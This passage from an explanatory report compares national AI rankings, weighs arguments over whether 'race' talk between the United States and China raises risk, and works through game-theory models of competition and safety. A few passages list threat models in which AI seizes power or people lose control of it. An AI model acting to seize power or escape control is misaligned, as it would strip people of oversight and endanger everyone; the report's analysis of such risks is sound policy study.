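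Castro and McLaughlin still count Britain as part of the EU. British firms received 57% of the EU's venture capital and private equity for AI in 2019. Without them, the EU's total falls from $3.2 billion to about $1.4 billion.

Adding up EU members' figures can also count the same thing twice. If a French and a German researcher write a paper together, both countries may get credit for it. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) leaves the EU unranked to avoid double counting.

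Averages have the opposite problem because they ignore size. *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026), from the technology industry association WITSA, gives Europe an average of 58.5 and Asia-Pacific 43.6, even though Asia-Pacific includes China. Scores per head can put an EU member first. Stanford's gives Luxembourg 46.84 and the United States 27.29, according to Aigazine, although Luxembourg is unlikely to build the next frontier model.

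Whether to add up the EU members' figures depends on what the members can do together. A combined figure makes sense for market size because they share a market. It makes less sense for computing power, unless governments and companies are willing to pool their chips for a single project.

### Changing the weights in a real ranking

Castro and McLaughlin published every weight and every score, which allows anyone to try different weights. They divided 100 points among six categories.

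| Category | Points available | United States | China | EU with Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development of AI companies | 25 | 15.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Data | 25 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 100 | 44.6 | 32.0 | 23.3 |

Giving all six categories equal weight hardly changes the result. The United States gets about 43 points, China 34 and the EU 23. But if adoption counts for 25 points rather than 10, and the other categories shrink in proportion, China beats the United States by 39.5 to 38.8. Someone who thinks wide use of AI matters most could easily choose such a weight.

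No set of weights for the six categories puts the EU first. It leads the United States only on adoption, where China is far ahead of both. The EU could win only if the weights within a category changed. For example, it had more AI researchers than the United States or China, so it would win a ranking based on that number alone.

China leads on adoption partly because its population is so large. The indicators measure how many workers were in firms adopting or piloting AI in 2018, and China had 252 million in adopting firms, compared with 36 million in the United States. The difference is much smaller as a share of all workers. When Castro and McLaughlin adjusted every indicator for the size of the workforce, China fell to third, with a score of 17.8, compared with 58.0 for the United States and 24.2 for the EU.

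The scores had hardly changed since the first edition, when the United States had 44.2 points, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5 (ITIF, 2019). But the second edition had new data for only about half of its indicators, so the similar scores don't necessarily mean that the three were stable.

Fierce Network's ranking, an opinion piece in the trade press, is a more extreme case. It compares countries by the strength of their "AI economy", with AI at work in factories, ports, hospitals and power systems. China comes first with 96.0 points, South Korea second, Sweden third, Finland fifth and Germany sixth. The United States, which has the best models, comes tenth with equal weights and third if AI and computing power count for more.

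### Opposite readings of Stanford's 2026 report

Stanford's annual AI Index is separate from its Vibrancy Tool. The Index's 2026 edition has 423 pages, most of them about individual measures. Journalists who want to name a winner therefore have to decide for themselves which measures matter most, and they rarely explain how they decided.

Business Today emphasised how small the gap in model performance had become, and AI-Radar similarly concluded that the American lead was no longer durable. Data Party THU, summarising the same report, wrote of widening gaps between the United States and China. CIW wrote that the two countries were converging on what their models could do, but diverging on the structural measures it expects to decide the long-term outcome.

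A headline based on one figure gives that figure a weight of 100%. The United States wins easily if only private investment counts, while China wins if only the number of patents counts, with nearly three times as many as the rest of the world combined. Both figures can be accurate, so checking them against the report can't settle which country leads.

Stanford's publications can support either side. Stanford HAI's *US Ahead In AI Innovation, Easily Surpassing China In Stanford’s New Ranking* described a widening gap in an earlier edition of the Vibrancy Tool, and in the newest edition China still has less than half the American score. A composite score can show a wide lead even when the performance gap is small, because a country's investment and infrastructure may grow quickly without making its best model much better than its nearest rival. The dates also differ, since the performance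 gap is from March 2026 and the newest Vibrancy scores stop at 2024.

### What makes a ranking useful

A ranking should at least publish its weights, because without them nobody can tell why a country won. Stanford and the Belfer Center also let users set their own. An earlier version of the Stanford tool seems to have avoided a single ranking. Swannell, in *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, reproduces what looks like that version's description, which calls such rankings "notoriously tricky". But adjustable weights help only readers who adjust them, and the news articles about India's third place quoted the default scores.

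A sensitivity test varies the weights, the scaling formula and the indicators within reasonable limits and measures how often the order changes. Fattorini and colleagues cite guidance recommending such checks from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Knowing that the United States stays first in Castro and McLaughlin's ranking until adoption counts for about 24% would be more informative than knowing that it scored 44.6 points.

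A ranking also needs a stated purpose, because the same fact can deserve opposite scores for different purposes. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of development and adoption from those of governance and ethics, and finds a few that try to cover both. Castro and McLaughlin offer 5 points for low regulatory barriers to using data, the maximum for any indicator, and rank the EU last. Rosenbach and colleagues give countries higher scores for passing more AI laws, though regulation has a weight of only 2.5%. A strict new law on training data could therefore lower Europe's score in one index and raise it in the other. An entrepreneur deciding where to train a model would care about the barriers, while an official looking for experienced regulators might prefer the count of laws.

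## The argument that race talk raises risk, and the case for racing

Whether describing AI development as a race makes it more dangerous is a separate question from who leads. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that it could. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the United States and its allies should build a lead and keep it. Aschenbrenner and many of his critics agree that the greatest risks come from a close race. They disagree mainly about whether hurrying would give the United States a comfortable lead or provoke a close race.

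### What the 2018 paper argued

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of running one and those of winning one. They wrote in November 2017, the year China set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody speeds up. Deciding how courts or hospitals should use AI takes long, open debate, which is harder to have when every delay seems to help an adversary. Such talk might also start a real race, which would give companies and governments a reason to cut corners on safety and oversight and would make conflict more likely. A victory would be dangerous too, because the winner would hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

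Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that AI researchers can help respond to these risks. For example, a researcher can point out that a supposed Chinese breakthrough is nothing special before officials cite it in a budget request. The paper also suggests describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration, such as a shared effort for the common good. Officials could honestly describe preventing an AI accident at a nuclear power station this way, since both countries would lose if one happened, but the description would fit poorly if two armies were buying target-recognition software to use against each other.

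Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers, so evidence of real competition doesn't refute their claim that race talk raises risk. But the claim is hard to test, because race talk and real competition have grown together and either could have caused any haste that followed.

### From talk to danger in five steps

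The argument is easier to test as a chain of causes and effects, any of which might fail.

| Step | How it could fail | What kind of evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders hear that there is a race | They mostly hear AI described in other ways | Speeches, government plans and lobbying |
| They come to believe it | They treat it as a slogan | Private remarks, and surveys that give people different descriptions of AI |
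| They value speed more and a rival's success less | They already felt that way for other reasons | Laboratory experiments and simulation games |
| They cut safety work or refuse to cooperate | They think safety serves their own interests | Formal models, and what companies and governments did when safety cost them time |
| Rivals notice and respond | Rivals follow plans of their own | Earlier arms races, and the timing of Chinese decisions |

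American leaders have certainly heard that there is a race. It is less clear whether they believe it, because a politician may call something a race only to get money for it. Private remarks are better evidence. Transformer cites Axios reporters who were told on background by President Biden's senior officials that every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

But the same officials kept an executive order on AI that David Sacks later said had "hamstrung" American companies, so people can believe in a race and still accept some rules that slow their own side. Race talk doesn't lead to one particular chip policy either. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to win the race, while Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology, which is a reason to sell more.

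A Cold War slogan shows how a leader might come to value a rival's success less. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall that "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials who thought this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

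Long chains of this kind tend to be less likely than they seem. If each of the last four steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be only 41%. But even an incomplete chain can do harm, because a government that drops its safety tests has raised the risk even if no rival notices. On the same assumption, the chance of reaching that step is 51%.

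Developers can also rush for reasons other than race talk. A company may cut its testing short because a domestic competitor is about to release a product, regardless of what anyone in Washington says about China. Evidence that developers are rushing is therefore not enough to show that race talk is the cause.

### Later versions of the warning

Paul Scharre of CNAS made a similar argument in 2019. He wrote that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind in AI. Countries that did so would endanger themselves as much as their opponents. An army that rushes to field an unreliable drone, for example, may see it attack its own troops. Scharre saw no need to fear a robot uprising, so someone who thinks AGI is decades away can still accept his argument.

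Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a stronger position in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger forms of the story almost exclusively in the West. The existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He also fears that China could conclude from American behaviour that it has to race, which would make the fiction true.

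His claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, accept that rivalry between the two countries over AI is inevitable for now. They object to the idea of a winner-takes-all race to AGI, which they think makes Americans overlook China's willingness to cooperate on safety. Pointing out that China wants to sell more models or build better weapons doesn't answer that objection.

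Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue against racing itself. They define it as letting the goal of reaching AGI before others drive most of one's decisions about advanced AI. A government that races avoids anything that might slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. The usual case for this rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Controlling it while competitors don't would give a decisive strategic advantage.
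- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Someone else is racing, or is likely to.

They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be a mistake. They list several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AGI might seize power for itself, or its owners might use it to dominate everyone else. Fear of a rival's AGI might start a war. A series of smaller disruptions might together cause society to collapse, or people might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer controlled anything important. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the rest. Five independent risks of 2% each would give a nearly 10% chance of at least one catastrophe.

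Some of these dangers depend on racing more than others. Fear of a rival's AGI clearly depends on it, but companies in a peaceful market could gradually hand decisions over to AI just to save money. The list is therefore a better argument for developing AI carefully than for blaming every danger on a race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also starts from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack to stop it. AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, because otherwise rivals could keep up. People are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge would have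 enormous power at home, after a hurried and secret project in which the public had no say. A country would have to overcome all three dangers to win.

This is a good argument against anyone who expects a decisive advantage, but it doesn't apply to smaller advantages. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally. A lead in finding software flaws, for example, might be well worth having without frightening China into starting a war.

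They also disagree with advocates of racing about what kind of problem the two governments face. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, the advocates see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which both would rather hold back and each races only if it expects the other to. Race talk would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, since both countries would race anyway, but in a trust dilemma an American president who promises to win gives Beijing a reason to stop holding back.

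A trust dilemma also has a more hopeful solution, since inspections showing that nobody was racing might be enough. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that seems doubtful because American companies pursue AGI with the same kinds of chips, and often the same models, that they use to serve customers. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre but would find it much harder to learn what they were computing.

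### The case for a lead

Advocates of racing first argue that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), who is worried by the competition, sees two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks only money and physical limits constrain them. If he is right, the American government would still be in a race even if it stopped talking about one.

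Aschenbrenner makes a related argument in *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thinks that even if China isn't racing yet, it has a clear path to becoming competitive once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", unless American laboratories get much better at protecting their secrets. On this view, finding no Chinese crash programme today is only slightly reassuring, because one could begin next year. He proposes building a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure in response.

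His second reason is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. If two rivals were level as AI began to improve itself, each would have to abandon caution for fear that the other would get there first. A country well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous moment and put more work into alignment, which means making AI act as its designers intend. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that a healthy lead would allow the United States to "cash in" part of it. The United States could then use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

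Another argument for speed is that alignment researchers may need advanced models to make progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject racing, describe two reasons for this. Results from weak models may not hold for stronger ones, and strong models may be able to do some of the research themselves. If so, a year of work with the most dangerous models could achieve more than several years of work before they exist. This is probably the best argument against going slower everywhere, but it also means that someone has to stop for long enough to do the work once those models arrive.

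In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed. She thinks much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI, when nobody can tell how close anyone is and governments may miscalculate. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period. This assumes that AGI's arrival would be obvious, which it probably wouldn't be. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster.

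Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and credited the idea to a RAND draft. As Transformer describes it, a coalition of countries would develop AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to important chips. It would offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and back the offer with the threat of a superior military. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

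The offer of benefits is meant to make the coalition's strength less frightening. It might appeal to a small country that wanted better medicine and had no nuclear weapons. To the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, it is an invitation to give up power, and the Soviet collapse of 1991 is their standard example of what they want to avoid. Katzke and Futerman reasonably think such statements give China and Russia grounds to fear for their security.

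The last reason for racing is that authoritarian control of advanced AI would itself be a catastrophe. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and censors, some of whom may refuse an order, while AI that did their jobs might never refuse. Aschenbrenner fears that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and to control their own populations completely. Such a regime might last indefinitely, because nobody inside or outside it would be strong enough to remove it.

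Rendall and colleagues call that fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator come to power in the United States. Courts, elections and a free press would make this harder there than in China, but they would offer less protection if a small group built the system in secret and had it working before anyone could object. The danger of authoritarian AI is therefore a reason to care who controls it and who can overrule them, as well as which country builds it.

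How much risk is worth taking to prevent Chinese domination depends on how bad one thinks it would be, so two people could agree on every fact about Chinese AI and still disagree about racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing would cut the chance of Chinese domination from 15% to 5% but raise the chance of everyone losing control of AI from 5% to 12%. Racing would then make sense only to someone who thought Chinese domination was more than 70% as bad as losing control.

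### Does naming a rivalry cause it?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essay, argues that his story helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The reply draws on work by Nathan Sears, who studied how governments dealt with threats to human survival in the 20th century and found that they failed to remove those threats because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, likewise worry less about whether the race framing is accurate than about its potential to be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

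There is a little direct evidence of this. The American AI Action Plan, whose first line announces a race for global dominance, came out in July 2025, just before an AI conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, attended the conference, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is what one would expect people in China to report if the last step of the chain is right, but it is one person's remark about a single document.

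The order of events partly undercuts the theory that race talk makes rivals race. American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017 in response to the Chinese government's plan, so Americans didn't invent the rivalry out of nothing. Fears of a Chinese AGI became common in Washington after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and if such talk made China race, one would expect some sign of it by now. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find that China isn't racing to AGI, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that it was. If China isn't racing, that is evidence against the claim that American talk quickly makes it race.

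The two claims can both be true. Chinese leaders may need years to change course, or they may lack the chips for a serious attempt. They may also pay more attention to what the United States does than to what it says, since a ban on selling advanced chips hurts Chinese companies whether or not anyone calls it part of a race. If so, race talk matters abroad mainly because it makes such measures easier to pass.

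Race talk may have a larger effect inside the United States, where it could do harm even if Chinese leaders ignored it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that American companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

The leader would first need a lead long enough to let it pause and still be ahead. American models are only about four to eight months ahead by most measures. If the leader stopped for six months while its rival kept going, a six-month lead would be gone, and the leader would have to take the next dangerous step without one.

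The leader also wouldn't know exactly how large its lead was. Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K3's lag runs from under three months to about seven. A cautious president determined not to fall behind would therefore have to keep any pause under three months, and even that would be risky if China had a secret project.

Building more data centres is an expensive way to widen the lead. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds about 3.25 months. Adding six months would require multiplying that advantage by 3.6, from roughly sevenfold to 25-fold, even if Chinese developers recovered none of the gap by copying. By the same estimate, preventing distillation would add about four and a half months without speeding up AI development. Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead may therefore support better security at American laboratories more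 strongly than it supports a trillion dollars of construction.

Even a large lead helps only if the leader chooses to use it to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as refusing to slow down, so Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to race for years and then choose to slow down. Its officials would have to recognise the right moment and overrule companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in going faster. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumes too readily that the US government would care about a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

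OpenAI's record isn't encouraging either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company promised its alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but reportedly never delivered it. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. A government under less commercial pressure might do better, but one that believed its survival depended on winning would have its own reasons not to wait.

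A leader could also make the world safer by sharing its safety methods. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If American researchers found a reliable way to align advanced AI, sharing it with China would shrink the American lead much less than a six-month pause would. But a method that made AI more obedient could also make it more useful to an army, so officials might want to keep it secret.

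### When a true warning does harm

An accurate warning can worsen the problem it describes. A true report that a bank is short of cash may lead customers to withdraw their money, which deepens the shortage. Aschenbrenner's claim that AI will decide who dominates the world could have a similar effect. If it is true, Americans need to know it. But people in Beijing can read it too, and his essay might help convince China that AGI is important, which is what he worries about.

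Critics of racing can also encourage it when they warn about AI's power. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, because each wants to benefit from it and control it. Someone who warns that superintelligence could kill everybody also tells generals that it would be extremely powerful, and generals who think they can control it may ignore the danger.

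Avoiding talk of a race also carries risks. If China began a secret programme, a public that had heard for years that the race was a fiction would be slow to believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does. Both judgements are reasonable today, but either could become wrong.

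How people phrase a warning probably matters too. After President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang could have written that Chinese models were an uncertain number of months behind American ones. A reader could just as easily conclude from that version that the United States should fund more safety research or open talks with Beijing as that it should restrict chip sales, whereas calling the situation a war makes talks sound like surrender.

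## Formal models of competition and safety

A slogan such as "America Must Win the AI War" can make a rival's victory seem almost as bad as a catastrophe. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to study how this belief affects safety. In their models, competitors neglect safety most when they are nearly level, precautions take a long time and losing seems terrible. They can show restraint when they fear catastrophe much more than defeat and each can see what the other is doing. The models can't show which of these descriptions fits the United States and China.

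### A race that rewards cutting corners

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It turns on enmity, or how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory to be. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is as bad as disaster. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
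- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- Disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety.
- Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*. After a disaster, everyone gets 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because it gets 1 if there is no disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

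*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and gives the same formula. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
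| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

If the leader's advantage is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2, so winning would be worth 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 (one minus the enmity) × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by making that cut. The follower never wins, but the threat that it might makes the leader accept a 50% risk of disaster.

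Race framing would enter this model as higher enmity, though that link is an interpretation, because enmity is an input to the equations and its causes are not modelled. But someone who hears for years that the losing country will live under the winner's rule may well come to think defeat nearly as bad as disaster. With an advantage of 0.3, enmity makes no difference below 0.3, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 50 percentage points of risk, and raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds only 20 more.

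If the two teams' enmities differ and both teams know who is ahead, only the follower's enmity affects the risk. The leader wins anyway, so how much it would mind losing makes no difference. If American developers lead and Chinese developers follow, American race talk adds to the risk in this model only if it makes an American victory look worse to people in China. The closest follower may instead be another American company, whose enmity may have more to do with profits than with China. When neither team knows who is ahead, however, each team's own enmity lowers its safety.

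Anything that makes defeat less painful lowers the risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away much of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the companies regard money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then effectively falls from 0.6 to 0.375, and with an advantage of 0.3 the risk falls from 50% to 20%. The companies would have to trust the winner to keep its promise once it had enough power to break it. Countries could make a similar promise, but it would be even harder to enforce.

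More teams make the race more dangerous. Bova and colleagues give a formula for the average risk when teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. When enmity and the maximum are both 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the top two of five are usually closer in capability. If the maximum rises to 4, the risk for two teams falls to 23%, because cutting corners can seldom make up for a lack of skill.

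### What teams know about each other

Information about rivals also raises the average risk, a result that *Racing to the precipice* presents as surprising. If two teams have enmity of 1 and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses safety of 0.5. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, and at 0.5 that gain exactly cancels the extra risk of disaster. The risk is therefore 50%, compared with an average of 67% when both teams know both capabilities.

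The average combines close races and one-sided ones, which differ greatly. When the teams know their capabilities, the risk is 1 − Δ, where Δ is the leader's advantage. Telling them where they stand therefore raises the risk if Δ is below 0.5 and lowers it if Δ is above 0.5. With capabilities spread evenly, Δ is below 0.5 in three-quarters of races.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also modelled races between unequal teams with incomplete information about capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites both models to support the claim that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are level. News that a rival has almost caught up would therefore be the most dangerous kind. The models would predict less caution from American developers if they had believed the April 2026 headlines about China closing the gap than if they had believed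 an estimate that put the gap at eight months.

### Safe and unsafe development over many rounds

Real developers make many decisions about safety and can change their minds. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. In each round, a developer can work safely, at some cost, or work unsafely and move *v* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers also earn a little in each round. A developer that works unsafely in every round loses everything with probability *p*.

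The developers in this model tend to copy whichever strategy has been doing well, rather than working out the best plan in advance. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others begin safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability *p*. Both would be better off working safely if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*.

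Developers may still not choose safety. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, being safe earns it half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Being unsafe earns it the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much on average, before allowing for speed and disaster. Greater speed multiplies that advantage by *v*, and the chance of avoiding disaster multiplies it by 1 − *p*. Safety therefore spreads only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

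If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two, regulation helps, because developers would do better if everyone were safe but tend to become unsafe. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers are careful without a regulator. Below 33%, regulation makes them worse off.

A 30% chance of disaster sounds far too high to leave unregulated, but the model allows it because it defines "social welfare" as the developers' own average payoff and ignores harm to anyone else. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize was worth, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 17%. The upper threshold wouldn't change, because developers would still ignore the harm to outsiders. Regulation would therefore help in more cases than in Han and colleagues' model.

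In long races, where the final prize is a million rounds away, earnings in each round matter more, and a developer caught being unsafe loses that round's earnings. With a 60% risk of disaster, unsafe developers take over in short races and safe ones in long races. Han and colleagues also find long races in which a regulator should encourage risk-taking, because developers stay careful even when the danger is small. This again ignores harm to outsiders. People who expect AGI within two years think they are in a short race, so talk of an approaching finish line could make developers less careful even if it didn't increase hostility.

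In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same game on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe development became less common under almost all conditions. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected firms, although this is more promising for hundreds of companies than for two governments.

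### When a pause can hold

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two self-interested countries could both pause the development of superintelligence. In their model, racing gives a country a better chance of winning but a 15% chance of losing control of the AI if it does win. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a winner-takes-all race a safe defeat is worth 0. A catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by *C*.

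The paper illustrates two levels of uncertainty about the outcome. At the lower level, its formulas give two thresholds for two evenly matched countries in such a race.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races, whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses, whatever the other does |

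If catastrophe is assigned a loss of 1.6, it is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above defeat. That condition is easy to meet if the catastrophe is human extinction. The middle range is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. If one country is well ahead, there is a fourth possibility, in which the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues' enmity parameter already allows the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of victory, because it measures where defeat lies between victory and disaster. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless present this as a change in their own model. In a winner-takes-all race, enmity equals 1/(1 + *C*), so the thresholds correspond to enmity of just under 0.4 and about 0.1. Two other changes matter more: countries must either race or pause, with nothing in between, and the stronger one might still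 lose. Under these assumptions, race framing that raised enmity from 0.3 to 0.5 would make a mutual pause impossible to sustain, not just reduce safety a little.

The thresholds depend on how dangerous racing is. If racing carried a 5% risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the loss from a catastrophe would have to reach 2.9 before a mutual pause could hold. The "pause" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban, because one of the two countries still wins in the end.

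Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes. However, the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, and public worry doesn't guarantee that a president will share it. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

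*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how each side responds to the other, which a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out. Each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. While either is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm gains from going further as long as the growth rate of its profits would exceed the rate at which disaster strikes.

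Competition makes that gain larger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the firms split the market equally whatever they do, they stop when the danger reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If being ahead wins a firm more of the market, they may continue until the danger reaches 0.8. They still stop eventually, because each firm immediately sees when the other stops and then has no reason to continue.

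This can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops today might lose ground for a year before its rival notices, and the danger would continue throughout. When detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone and disaster is certain.

Trust also matters. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would already like to stop together, but each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Race framing could therefore do harm by convincing each government that the other would never stop, even if it didn't make defeat seem any worse. Faster detection doesn't always help, because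 it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances at full speed and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate:

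- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and keeping pace with safety research isn't.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace still is.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research runs at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger, because the firms give up less growth to keep pace with it. The model also implies that firms find it hardest to cooperate against a fairly small danger.

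Secret progress makes cooperation harder in this model too. If safety research halves the pace of development, a firm that hides its newest models for a year could race during that time and gain a lead worth six months of full-speed development. In the middle range, if the danger never grows too large, firms continue to hold back only if the delay before rivals see new models is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten this delay.

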